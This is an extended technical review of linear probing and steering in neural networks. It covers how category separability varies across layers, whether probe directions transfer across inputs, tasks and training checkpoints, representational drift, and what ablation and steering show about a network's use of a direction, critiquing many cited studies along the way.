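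In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) compared such choices in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a model that handles text and images. The task was to detect whether a text contained a concept, such as joy. They scored each token by its inner product with a direction for the concept, then combined the scores in several ways. The table gives the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

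| Text data set | Random token | Last token | Average of tokens | Strongest tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

The last token did about as well as a random one, even though it can draw on the whole text. A model doesn't necessarily collect information at a token where it is available, especially if it isn't needed to predict the next token. On a set of images, Goldberg and colleagues also measured the proportion of tokens showing a concept that scored above 98% of the tokens from images without it. This proportion grew with depth and leveled off in the middle layers at only about 0.4 on average. A profile based on all tokens would therefore miss how clearly a minority of them indicate the concept.

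### Separable first, aligned with the output later

Even when the category is the answer the model has to give, a probe may be able to read it from much earlier layers than the output layer can. This can happen during in-context learning, where a prompt contains a few solved examples, such as film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a new review for the model to label.

A probe can use any weights, but the model's output must compare the scores of the two label words, which amounts to using the fixed weights u_positive − u_negative. Suppose the centroids for positive and negative reviews are 6 apart, with noise of variance 1 in every direction and the decision threshold halfway between them. If the line joining the centroids makes an angle θ with the output's weights, the output's accuracy is Φ(3 cos θ). This is 50% at 90 degrees, 93% at 60 degrees and 99.9% at 0 degrees,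 while the best probe reaches 99.9% at every angle. Later layers can therefore make the output much more accurate by rotating the representation, without making the classes more separable.

*Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage pattern in which the classes form separate clusters in the early to middle layers, and alignment with the label words sharpens later. Choraria and colleagues credit the finding to *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho, Zhong and Inoue, 39th NeurIPS conference) and also report a replication.

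They examined the later stage in one of their own experiments by applying the unembedding matrix to the intermediate vectors of Llama-3-8B. This technique, known as the logit lens, shows which tokens each layer would predict. The task was to label the sentiment of film reviews. With solved examples in the prompt, the prediction narrowed to the label words in the later layers, but without them it remained spread over many tokens. This result is consistent with late alignment, but it doesn't show whether the model favored the correct label or at which layer the reviews first became separable.

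The two-stage result may not extend to categories that the model isn't asked to name. Next-token prediction doesn't require the difference between idiomatic and conventional sentences to line up with the words "idiomatic" and "conventional".

### Several peaks for one concept

Henry's Concept Allocation Zone is meant to describe the whole profile across layers instead of a single best layer. Henry, an independent researcher, published the preprint in May 2026 and substantially corrected it in August. It covers 35 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters and seven concepts, including negation, causation and credibility. For each concept, Henry used 250 pairs of contrasting texts and recorded the last token of each text.

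The main measure, separation, is the distance between centroids, normalized by spread. A zone is the stretch of layers around a peak in separation, bounded by the low points on either side. The zones cover every layer by design, so the existence of a zone means little, but the number and position of zones are informative. Concepts averaged 2.20 zones per model. The detector merges peaks only if the dip between them is less than 3% of the highest peak, so some of these zones may reflect small changes in separation.

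Henry also measured coherence, the share of variance along the first principal component when both categories are pooled. This measure doesn't use the labels, so it can be high when separation is low. For causation in OPT-2.7B, separation peaked at layers 1, 4 and 23 of 32. Coherence peaked about a quarter of the way through the model, near a low point in separation, and was falling by layer 23.

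A rogue dimension could produce such a mismatch. In the 2,880-dimension example, the first principal component runs along the line between the centroids and accounts for 0.35% of the variance. If one coordinate perpendicular to that line had a variance of 2,880 instead of 1, coherence would rise to 50% and the spread-normalized distance would fall from 0.11 to 0.08, but the best linear probe would be as accurate as before.

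The cosine similarity between the difference-of-means directions at neighboring layers shows whether the separating direction turns from one layer to the next. Separation and coherence cannot show this. The similarity sometimes fell to 0.35 at the low points between peaks. Henry also compared the directions at early and late peaks in 34 combinations of concept and model. The average cosine similarity ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 depending on the concept, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

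Sampling error probably can't explain cosines this low, because with 250 examples per category the earlier formula gives a split-half ceiling above 0.9 whenever separation is at least 0.3. The same concept can therefore be separable at two depths along rather different directions, and a probe fitted at one depth may work poorly at the other. It isn't clear whether a model has two distinct representations of the concept or one whose direction changes gradually. The first version described an abrupt transition, but Henry withdrew this claim after a further check showed no reliable match between the low points in separation and the changes in direction.

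Other corrections show how sensitive the peaks are to the data. The average number of zones fell from 3.4 to 2.20 after Henry rebuilt the data set with the full 250 pairs. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the main peak for credibility moved from layer 29 to layer 45, and a second peak for causation disappeared. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all the texts, so the profiles also depend on how that model expresses each concept. When a companion study repeated the analysis on four models with texts from 14 generators, the types of concept stayed in roughly the same order, but individual peaks shifted by a median of 9.4% of the network's depth.

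Henry published seven predictions before the full analysis, and the revised paper confirms none of them. One was that early peaks reflect individual words and later peaks reflect meaning composed from several words. If so, directions at early peaks should resemble the input vectors of related words more closely than those at later peaks, but the cosine was about 0.02 at both. Vocabulary could still play a role, because even the first layer can transform a word's vector before the measurement.

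### Onset, peak and plateau

Much of the apparent disagreement about where categories separate comes from comparing different measures. The onset is the first layer whose score passes a threshold, the peak is the layer with the highest score, and a plateau is a run of layers with similarly good scores. The Bloom study reports an onset at layer 4, while the TruthfulQA result for Llama-3.1-8B is a peak at layer 13. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that cognitive levels separate nine layers earlier than correct and incorrect answers.

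Using the same threshold for both wouldn't by itself fix the comparison. Raimondi and Gabbrielli set theirs at 90% accuracy. On TruthfulQA, the linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B reached only 82.5% at its best layer, so it would have no onset. A 90% threshold is also harder to reach with six categories than with two. Placing the threshold halfway between chance and the profile's best accuracy would make profiles easier to compare, but it would produce an onset even when the best accuracy is poor.

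The layer where separability first reaches the threshold can also differ between models. It was layer 2 of 36 in Qwen3-4B, layer 4 of 32 in both Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model derived from it, and layer 11 of 34 in Gemma-3-4B. Raimondi and Gabbrielli chose layer 5 as a common reference for comparing the models, although Gemma didn't reach the threshold until six layers later. Requiring several consecutive layers above the threshold is safer, because a single crossing may be due to chance in a small data set, and a zigzagging profile like Gemma 2's can cross several times.

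A probe's best layer means little when its performance plateaus across layers. On a set of simple true and false statements, Aiersilan's linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B peaked at layer 32 and the nonlinear probe at layer 28, both with an AUROC of 1.00. Several late layers did equally well, so which one ranked first was arbitrary.

When a profile has several peaks, researchers must also decide which one to report. Henry predicted that concepts would appear in a similar order in different models. Across 29 models, the median rank correlation with the average order was 0.05 when a concept's depth was that of its highest-scoring zone, and 0.43 when it was that of its tallest peak. The zone score takes into account a peak's prominence, coherence and width. Henry treats 0.05 as the main result because it follows the paper's final definition, and counts the prediction as unsupported.

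Layer numbers are not directly comparable across these studies. Layer 0 is the input in the studies by Aiersilan and by Bollepally and colleagues, but the output of the first transformer layer in Henry's, so Henry's layer 4 corresponds to layer 5 in the other two.

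## Does a separating direction hold when the inputs, the data or the model change?

A probe can classify held-out examples almost perfectly and still depend on a direction that works only for one kind of input, one dataset or one version of the model. The separating direction can change between layers, and also within a single layer when any of these changes.

When the inputs, the data or the model change, training a new probe tests whether the categories are still separable, and applying the old probe tests whether its direction still separates them. The cosine between the old and new directions shows whether the direction has moved. Studies often run one of these tests and draw conclusions that require another.

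### Many directions can separate the same examples

In the earlier eight-point example, the weights (2, −1) sort every point correctly, and so do any weights (1, −k) with k between 0 and 2/3, a range of directions covering about 34 degrees. Leaving out the point (4, 1) widens the range to 90 degrees. All the directions in the range are equally accurate on the sample, so the choice between them depends on the training method and on a few points near the boundary.

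Two probes can have perpendicular weights and still classify every input the same way. If the first two coordinates of a layer always have equal values, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) give every input the same score, although their cosine is 0. A low cosine between weight vectors is therefore weak evidence that two probes use different information. Correlating their scores on the same inputs is a better test.

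A poorly chosen direction can also separate categories well if they are far apart. If two centroids are 10 apart in a space with many dimensions, and the noise has variance 1 in every direction, a probe whose direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the best one is still right 99.4% of the time. Two such probes have a cosine of only 0.25 with each other if their errors are unrelated.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) reports a milder case in the language model Qwen3-0.6B, using 200 math problems and 200 factual questions. Near layer 15 of 28, the difference-of-means direction and a trained probe's direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.73, yet both separated the two groups almost perfectly.

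### Reworded and noisy inputs

A direction that separates true statements from false ones can fail on negated statements even when the two categories remain separable. Suppose one coordinate is +1 when a statement pairs a city with the right country and −1 when it doesn't. The coordinate is +1 for both "Paris is in France", which is true, and "Paris is not in France", which is false, so negation reverses its relation to truth. A probe trained on the plain statements has an AUROC of 1 on them and 0 on the negated ones, but a new probe with the opposite sign separates the negated statements perfectly.

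Something similar may happen in real models. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on plain statements failed on negated ones. Haller and colleagues later trained a new nonlinear probe on negated statements in Llama 3.1 8B, and it did about as well as on the originals. They conclude that the fault lay in the old probes, not in the representation.

Most of their other changes reduced separability itself. They tested ten models on true and false statements altered by typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order ("Much to learn, you still have") or machine translation into French and Spanish. They measured how unusual the altered text was by its perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to the tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of simple facts, AUROC started at 0.96 or higher and fell as perplexity rose. Translation lowered AUROC more than perplexity would predict.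 If a well-trained new probe does badly on the altered statements, we can't expect an old probe of the same kind to do better.

The decline was at least as steep for questions that the model answered correctly on a standard benchmark. Its size is harder to judge because the paper reports slopes of −1.76 and −0.53 in two comparisons that use the same model, benchmark and type of probe. Its slopes are therefore best compared only within one analysis. The input changes also differ from everyday rewording. Haller and colleagues explain that natural paraphrases with the same meaning are hard to generate reliably, and heavy typos may remove information that any reader would need.

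*Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (Rajput, 2026) measured how much of a probe's performance remains when random noise is added to input images. The network was a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 in several ways. One was adversarial training, which uses images altered to raise the loss as much as possible. Another method trains on noisy copies of the images, and a third also penalizes differences between an image's activations and those of its noisy copy. The table's spread ratio is the average distance within a class divided by the average distance between class centroids, so a low value means compact classes.

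| Training | Spread ratio | Probe accuracy, clean images | Retained at noise 0.1 | Retained at noise 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.093 | 68.2% | 0.768 | 0.520 |
| Adversarial | 1.353 | 67.3% | 0.948 | 0.860 |
| Noisy copies | 1.074 | 78.7% | 0.937 | 0.860 |
| Noisy copies with penalty | 0.904 | 79.6% | 0.916 | 0.830 |

Adversarial training produced the least compact classes, but its retention under noise was at least as high as any other method's, so compact classes don't guarantee that a probe will withstand noise. Retention can also make a network with low clean accuracy look better than it is. If retention is the fraction of clean accuracy that remains, accuracy under the stronger noise is about 58% with adversarial training, 68% with training on noisy copies and 35% with ordinary training. The retention figures for adversarial training come from a single run, and all three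 alternatives to ordinary training prepared the network for altered images.

### Correct answers on different tasks

A direction that separates correct from incorrect answers on one set of questions may not do so on another. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues had three language models answer questions from seven datasets and used another language model to judge the answers. They then trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the other six. Their main results are for the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B.

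Probes trained on general-knowledge questions transferred fairly well to other general-knowledge questions, but probes for biology and math mostly didn't transfer. The cosine similarity between two probes was usually below 0.5, but it was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and NQ, two general-knowledge datasets where each one's probe worked on the other.

"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for these results. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The cosine explained only 35% of the variation in how much AUROC a probe lost on a new dataset. The loss may therefore have other causes, although Azizian and colleagues attribute it to the difference in direction.

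They also trained sparse probes, which set most weights to zero, and found that probes for different tasks used almost entirely different coordinates, with less than 15% overlap for most pairs. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because when several coordinates carry the same information, a sparse probe tends to keep only one or a few of them, and small differences between samples can change which ones it keeps. Probes trained on two halves of the same dataset would show how much overlap to expect when the task doesn't change.

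A probe trained on six datasets did much worse on the seventh than one trained on that dataset. Yet a probe trained on all seven did nearly as well on each task as a probe trained only on that task. Both results could occur if, for example, each task separated correct from incorrect answers along a direction perpendicular to the others, with centroids 6 apart and noise of variance 1. A probe for one task would then be at chance on the other six, but the sum of the seven directions would have an AUROC of 0.95 on every task. One direction can therefore work across many tasks even if no task's own direction transfers, as long as the training data include every task.

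Adding up the seven specialized probes worked about as well as training one probe on everything. Azizian and colleagues take this as further evidence that the directions are nearly perpendicular, because overlapping directions would interfere. But directions that point the same way would also add up without interference, since only opposing directions would cancel.

Separate clusters of activations for different tasks have been suggested as the reason probes fail to transfer, but a gap between clusters can't be the whole explanation. Shifting all of a task's activations by the same amount doesn't change the AUROC within that task, although it could ruin accuracy because the old cut-off would be in the wrong place.

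*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports even lower agreement. It compares directions from ARC-Challenge, the biology part of MMLU, and TruthfulQA in five models. No pair of directions had a cosine above 0.31, and most cosines were below 0.17 in absolute value. ARC-Challenge and the biology part of MMLU both consist of science questions, but their directions had a cosine below 0.16 in three of the models, so a shared subject doesn't guarantee a shared direction. Small samples could explain part of the low agreement, because they lower the cosine between any two estimated directions.

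Other work has found better transfer between more similar tasks. Azizian and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Azaria and Mitchell in which probes trained on simple factual statements about some subjects could judge statements about another. Those statements were much more alike than biology questions and math problems are. The evidence suggests that a direction can hold across closely related tasks, but it gives little support for a single truth direction that can be learned from any task and used on all the others.

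### Changing what counts as true

The labels can change even when the activations don't. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, using a method they call P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth). They used sixteen models with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters and statements about city locations, medical treatments and word definitions. Some statements were true, some were false, and others were neither because they concerned invented names ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates") or well-known fiction ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean").

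The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to separate the true statements from all the others.
2. Move one group, such as the statements with invented names, to the "true" side and train the probe again on the same activations.
3. Apply both probes to the same held-out true statements.
4. Count the retractions, which are true statements that the first probe labels true and the second doesn't.

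Moving the invented names to the "true" side caused the most retractions in every domain. The rate was highest for word definitions, at 32.7% of all held-out true statements, including those the first probe had already missed. Of the 6,915 true statements that the first probe labeled true, the second retracted 3,233, or 47%.

Dies and colleagues explain the pattern by familiarity. The training data probably included the fictional places and words, but not the invented ones. Activations for invented names lay close to those for real statements, while activations for fiction mostly lay further away. Moving the nearby points across the probe's boundary requires rotating the boundary through a crowded region, which leaves some true statements on the wrong side.

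But the pattern reversed when Dies and colleagues repeated the experiment with a difference-of-means probe. The table, calculated from their counts, gives retractions as a share of the statements that each probe first labeled true.

| Domain | Main probe, invented names | Main probe, fiction | Difference of means, invented names | Difference of means, fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2.3% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 24.4% |
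| Medical treatments | 5.8% | 0.8% | 3.3% | 52.0% |
| Word definitions | 46.8% | 5.9% | 2.6% | 19.1% |

With the difference of means, fiction causes by far the most retractions. Dies and colleagues regard this as a flaw of that probe, since adding a distant group to a category moves its centroid a long way. This explains the reversal well, but the main result also depends on how a probe responds to new labels. The activations stay the same when the labels change, so both sets of retractions measure how far a particular kind of boundary moves, and neither can show that the representation is unstable.

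The amount of relabeling also varied. Statements with invented names made up most of the new "true" category for word definitions (3,500, compared with 2,469 true statements), 39% of it for cities and 25% for medicine. These shares alone can't explain the results, because medicine had more retractions than cities. Familiarity doesn't fully explain them either, since labeling random vectors as true caused 183 retractions for cities, almost as many as the 213 for invented names.

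Dies and colleagues ran a parallel test on the models' answers by putting 100 of the invented or fictional statements in the prompt and asking whether a real statement was true, false or neither. Invented names again caused the most retractions, between 21.4% and 36.3% of all the true statements. But the baseline prompts contained no extra statements, so some of the effect may come from adding 100 statements of any kind. The order of the domains also reversed, with cities the least stable and word definitions the most stable.

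### Before and after reinforcement learning

Training changes the network, which can move a separating direction. Two studies examined models trained on math problems with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. Their results appear to conflict on how much this training changes a model's representations.

Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version that had undergone such training. A new probe separated math problems from factual questions with an AUROC of 1.00 in both models, but the direction changed. The cosine between the old and new difference-of-means directions, averaged over the 28 layers, was 0.453, an angle of 63 degrees, and the cosine for the trained probes was 0.445. Similarity was highest in the earliest layers and lowest, at 0.17, around layer 15.

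The trained probes' directions are hard to interpret because many directions could have reached the same score. The difference of means doesn't have this problem, because the data determine it completely. Sampling error is an unlikely explanation for the change. With 200 examples per group, it would produce a cosine as low as 0.45 only if the distance between the centroids were less than a tenth of the typical spread, and the two groups form visibly distinct clusters in the last layer. The change is therefore probably real, but reinforcement learning may not account for all of it, because Nabi used a custom implementation of the original model and didn't train the other version.

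Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, studied another small model, OLMo-2-1B, at 13 training checkpoints. They took math problems that the model had solved, inserted an arithmetic error into an early step and let the model continue. At each checkpoint, they trained new probes to detect the error from the activations. For one kind of error, adding 3 to a number, AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840, a range no wider than the uncertainty in each measurement.

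Bangera and Gupta also compared all the layers at five of the checkpoints and found nearly identical profiles. On average, AUROC was close to chance at the input, peaked at 0.983 at layer 6 and declined to 0.811 at the last layer. It varied between checkpoints by more than the study's margin for noise only at layer 13. The absolute values are less certain than their stability. At layer 11, AUROC was 0.933 in this comparison but roughly 0.82 in the main one. They attribute the higher value to having about 208 examples of one type instead of 174, but that seems a large gain for so few extra examples.

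| | Nabi | Bangera and Gupta |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | The original and one trained version | 13 checkpoints, from step 200 to step 2,600 |
| Categories | Math problems and factual questions | Solutions with and without an inserted error |
| AUROC of a new probe | 1.00 before and after | 0.80 to 0.84 |
| Cosine between directions | About 0.45 on average | Not measured |
| Old probe on a later model | Not tested | Not tested |

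The studies don't contradict each other. Both found almost no change in the performance of a new probe, the only measure they share. Only Nabi compared directions, so the error direction in OLMo-2-1B could have turned just as far without affecting any of the profiles.

Bangera and Gupta nevertheless conclude that an error detector trained on the original model should work at later checkpoints. Their results give some indirect support. A probe trained to tell early checkpoints from late ones reached an AUROC of 0.93 at the final answer but was near chance at the intermediate reasoning steps, so the activations at those steps can't have shifted much in a common direction. They could still have rotated around their average without the probe detecting it. The first checkpoint also came after 200 training steps, so the study can't show any earlier change.

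Nabi's result doesn't show that an old probe would fail, either. In the earlier example with centroids 10 apart, a probe at a cosine of 0.45 to the best direction would still be 98.8% accurate, and with centroids 6 apart it would be 91% accurate. How much a given rotation lowers accuracy depends on how far apart the categories are and on the scatter along the old direction.

### Representational drift

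A hidden layer can change even when the network's output doesn't. Neuroscientists call a gradual change of this kind representational drift, and they have observed it in several species and brain regions while behavior stayed the same. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyze how it can happen in a network with two linear layers. The network computes

ŷ = W₂W₁x,

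where x is the input, W₁x is the hidden activation and ŷ is the output. Take any invertible matrix Q, replace W₁ with QW₁, and replace W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The output is then

W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x,

exactly as before, but every hidden activation h has become Qh. The second layer has compensated for the change in the first. A probe trained on the old activations gets no such compensation. To give the same scores as before, its weights w would have to become (Q⁻¹)ᵀw.

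The coordinate swap in the eight-point example is one such Q. If the second layer computes 2h₁ − h₂ before the swap and −h₁ + 2h₂ after it, the output is the same for every input, even though the old probe's accuracy falls to chance.

Braun and colleagues simulated a random walk through weight settings that all compute the same function. A linear decoder fitted to the hidden layer at the start quickly became inaccurate. They also examined the solutions with the smallest possible weights. The hidden layers of these solutions differ only by rotations and reflections, so the distance between any two inputs' representations is the same in all of them. A measure based on distances would therefore show no change, even when the directions turn and old decoders fail.

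Nonlinear networks have less freedom than linear ones, but they still have a good deal. In a network with ReLU units, one can reorder the units, or multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, without changing any output. In a digit classifier with 1,024 hidden units, Braun and colleagues rearranged the activations of 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image.

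These results show that drift is possible, but not that ordinary training causes it. Braun and colleagues imposed the changes themselves and assumed nothing about how a network learns. They also proved that, in the linear network, the solutions least affected by random noise in the weights have fixed distances between inputs. Such noise could therefore limit changes in distance, but it wouldn't stop the directions from rotating.

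Nabi suggests that reinforcement learning may have expressed the same information in new coordinates, as Q does. The cosine between two directions can't test this, because it would also fall if only the direction separating math from factual questions had changed. A more direct test would estimate Q from the activations of many unlabeled inputs in both models, use it to convert the old probe, and test the converted probe on new examples. If the converted probe worked and the original didn't, a change of coordinates would explain the original's failure.

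## Does the network use the distinction that a probe finds?

A probe can separate two categories by a difference in the activations that has no effect on anything the network does. Three claims about a layer are therefore worth keeping apart:

- A probe can read the category from the layer's activations.
- A later layer reads it, so changing the part of the activation that carries the category would change later activations.
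- The output depends on it, so the same change would alter the network's answer.

Suppose a layer has three coordinates, all equal to +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. No later layer uses the first. The next layer copies the second, but nothing after that uses the copy. The output depends only on the third. A probe on any one of them is always right, so probing can't show how their effects differ. Researchers have to change each coordinate while the network is running and check whether later layers or the output change.

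### Removing, adding and replacing

Three interventions are common. In the formulas, h is an activation, m is the average activation, and v is a direction of length 1.

- Removing a direction gives every input the same value along it: h′ = h − [(h − m)·v]v. If the output depends on that value, the network should get worse at telling the categories apart.
- Adding a direction, or steering, moves every activation by the same vector: h′ = h + λs. The steering vector s is often the difference of means, and λ sets the strength.
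- Replacing an activation, or activation patching, inserts the activation that another input produced at the same layer and position. A narrower version replaces only the value along v.

To test the second claim, researchers compare later activations with and without the change. To test the third, they compare outputs.

The direction that best separates two categories can be a poor one to remove when trying to erase the distinction between them. In the earlier eight-point example, the weights (2, −1) classify every point correctly, but removing that direction leaves one that still separates the categories with an AUROC of 0.81. Removing the difference of means, which classifies the points less accurately, leaves both categories with the same four values.

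### What the tests leave open

A network may still use a category even if removing a direction has no effect, because it may hold redundant copies. For example, if the output depends on the sign of h₁ + h₂ and both coordinates carry the category, removing either one changes no answers, but removing both destroys the distinction. Houghton and colleagues found that word-specific probes could still distinguish nouns from verbs after the general noun–verb direction was removed, which suggests that real models have similar redundancy. Attention may also have copied the information to other tokens at an earlier layer. Or the measure may be too coarse, because a very confident model can become less confident without changing its answer.

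A change in the output can also mislead, because the intervention may create activations that the network never produces by itself. In the earlier example with noise variances of 100 and 0.01, the centroids are 10 standard deviations apart along the second coordinate. Removing that coordinate puts every activation halfway between them, 5 standard deviations from either. Steering by twice the gap puts category A 10 standard deviations beyond category B. Later layers may be unable to process such activations, so the answers might change even if those layers don't normally use the coordinate.

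Researchers often compare the effect of moving an activation along the probe's direction with the effect of moving it the same distance in random directions. This rules out the possibility that a push in any direction would have the same effect, but not that the push works by disrupting the network's computation. If activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one coordinate and 0.1 along another, a step of length 1 is a tenth of a standard deviation along the first and 10 standard deviations along the second. Replacing the whole activation with one from another input avoids this problem at that position, but it changes everything else that differs between the two inputs, and the new activation may not fit with those of the other tokens.

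### When steering vectors work

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Joschka Braun, 2025) looks for properties of activations that predict whether steering works. The experiments used layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 data sets of two-choice questions. Each data set is about one behavior, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later.

Braun ran the model on each of 250 questions twice, first with the answer that matched the behavior filled in and then with the other answer, and subtracted the second activation from the first. The steering vector was the average of these differences. Braun then added it to the model's activations while the model answered 500 new questions, and measured the change in the matching answer's score (its logit) relative to the other answer's.

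Steering raised the relative score of the matching answer on average, but about a third of all answers moved the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across data sets. If each letter were the matching answer half the time, a vector that only made the letter "A" more likely would move half the answers the wrong way. For the share to be much lower, later layers must combine the added direction with the question, which determines which letter matches the behavior. Successful steering is therefore evidence that later layers can use the direction.

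Two properties predicted success. The first was agreement, the average cosine between the individual difference vectors and their mean, s. If each difference vector is s plus an unrelated deviation of typical length E, the cosine is about

‖s‖ / √(‖s‖² + E²),

so an agreement of 0.5 means that the deviations are about 1.7 times as long as s. The second was separation, the gap between the two sets of activations along the difference-of-means line, divided by their standard deviation along it. Higher values of either went with larger effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way, and both rank correlations were statistically significant. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, report the same relationships for the same model and data sets.

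The thesis also shows activations from a less steerable data set that overlap along the difference-of-means line but separate completely along the directions of trained classifiers. Braun fitted the classifiers to the same 1,000 activations shown in the plot, each with 4,096 coordinates. By Cover's count, a linear boundary can separate that many points however they are labeled, so the plot isn't evidence of a category that is separable but hard to steer.

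Agreement predicts which behaviors a model can be steered toward, but raising it doesn't necessarily improve steering. Braun compared seven prompt formats, some of which put an instruction or solved examples before each question to encourage or discourage the behavior. These additions increased agreement, probably because the same text shifted every activation in a similar way, but no format steered clearly better than the others. Vectors from different formats had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet tended to succeed on the same data sets.

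Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the comparison to six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, 38 data sets and many layers. They defined steerability as how much the matching answer's relative score rises per unit of λ. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

‖s‖² / (V₊ + V₋),

where V₊ and V₋ are the total variances of the two sets of activations. If the variances are equal, this is the amount by which the earlier ratio of squared distances, 1 + ‖Δ‖²/(2V), exceeds 1. Its correlation with steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82 in every model and 0.76 overall, so it accounted for about 58% of the variance. For agreement, the correlations were between 0.63 and 0.82.

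Part of this relationship may come from the length of the steering vector s. If the relative score were a weighted sum w·h of the activations h, adding s with multiplier λ would change the score by λ(w·s), so a vector twice as long would double the measured steerability. A longer s also raises the signal-to-noise ratio. Braun added each vector at its full length, and the more steerable data sets had longer difference vectors. Bhattarai and Alhanai's results have the same weakness if they also added vectors at full length, as is usual for this method. Repeating the tests with vectors of equal length would show how much the direction matters.

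Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that the ratio predicts success because it shows how closely s matches the direction that represents the behavior. In artificial data with a known true direction, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between s and that direction. But random noise is unlikely to be the main problem in real data sets of this size. In most of Braun's data sets, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from all 500, while the overlap between the two sets of pairs would alone give about 0.55. If s points the wrong way, the more likely cause is a consistent difference between the two sets of answers other than the behavior.

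### Does stability add anything to separability?

In *The Geometric Canary*, Raju argues that separability may be necessary for steering but that stability ensures control. The paper's main score, supervised Shesha, is the Spearman correlation between two lists that cover all pairs of inputs. The first list contains the cosine distance for each pair, and the second contains 0 if the pair has the same label and 1 if the labels differ.

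Despite its name, this score measures separability. Unlike the coordinate-split version, it doesn't compare two halves of anything or test whether a result survives a change. For two equally common categories, the score is about √3 × (P − ½), where P is the probability that a pair from different categories is further apart than a pair from the same category. Average scores were 0.60 for artificial sentences about sentiment and 0.23 for the film reviews in SST-2, which correspond to values of P of about 0.85 and 0.63.

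Raju's steering test also differs from the others. It used 69 sentence encoders for the artificial data and 35 for two standard data sets, SST-2 and MNLI (in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither). For each encoder, Raju trained a linear probe, shifted the encoder's output along a direction taken from the probe's weights, and recorded the largest drop in the probe's accuracy. The table gives rank correlations with this drop across encoders.

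| Measure | Artificial sentences | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised Shesha | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Fisher's criterion | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Silhouette score | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Coordinate-split Shesha | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Supervised Shesha, with Fisher and silhouette held fixed | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Coordinate-split Shesha, with Fisher and silhouette held fixed | 0.05 | −0.04 | 0.10 |

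Supervised Shesha adds predictive value when the other two scores are held fixed. Because it measures separability, this suggests that the other two scores miss part of separability, not that stability also matters. The coordinate-split score, which measures a kind of stability, adds almost nothing.

Some of the high correlations also result from the test's design. When two categories are equally common, a large enough shift puts every input on the same side of the boundary and reduces accuracy to 50%. The drop is the original accuracy minus 50 percentage points, so an encoder whose categories are hard to separate can't score well. Because no later layer processes the shifted vectors, the test shows how easily a shift can make a probe misclassify inputs, not whether the model uses the direction.

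### Distinctions that don't appear in the answers

A model can represent a distinction clearly without acting on it in the expected way. In an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 3,369 questions from the SelfAware data set, a linear probe at about layer 15 separated answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy. But the model declined to answer 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and 27% of the answerable ones, so its refusals didn't follow the distinction.

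Weak representation of the unanswerable questions doesn't explain why the model answered some of them. Along the difference-of-means direction, where lower values mean "unanswerable", the unanswerable questions that the model answered averaged −1.82, and those it declined averaged −1.47. The model therefore represented the questions it answered as slightly more unanswerable, on average, than those it declined.

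It is less clear that the model represented whether a question was answerable but failed to use that information. The answerable questions came from existing benchmarks and the unanswerable ones didn't, so the probe may partly have detected the source. Some of the unanswerable questions were subjective or hypothetical, and a thoughtful discussion can be a better response to those than a refusal. A small language model classified responses as refusals or not, and only 15 were checked by hand. The experiment also included no intervention, so the distinction may affect the answers in ways other than refusal.

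*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a similar gap for numbers. Cacioli placed the numbers 4 to 20 in ordinary sentences and averaged each number's activations at every layer of six language models, then compared two predictions of how far apart the averages should be. The first used only the difference between the numbers' logarithms. The second added a fixed amount when one number had one digit and the other had two.

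In all six models, the second prediction fitted the measured distances better at every layer in the middle range that Cacioli treated as primary. Its rank correlation with those distances was higher by an average of 0.02 to 0.09, depending on the model. At the boundary between two and three digits, the advantage was 0.16 to 0.48. Neither an artificial boundary at 15 nor the boundary between hot and cold temperatures gave an advantage.

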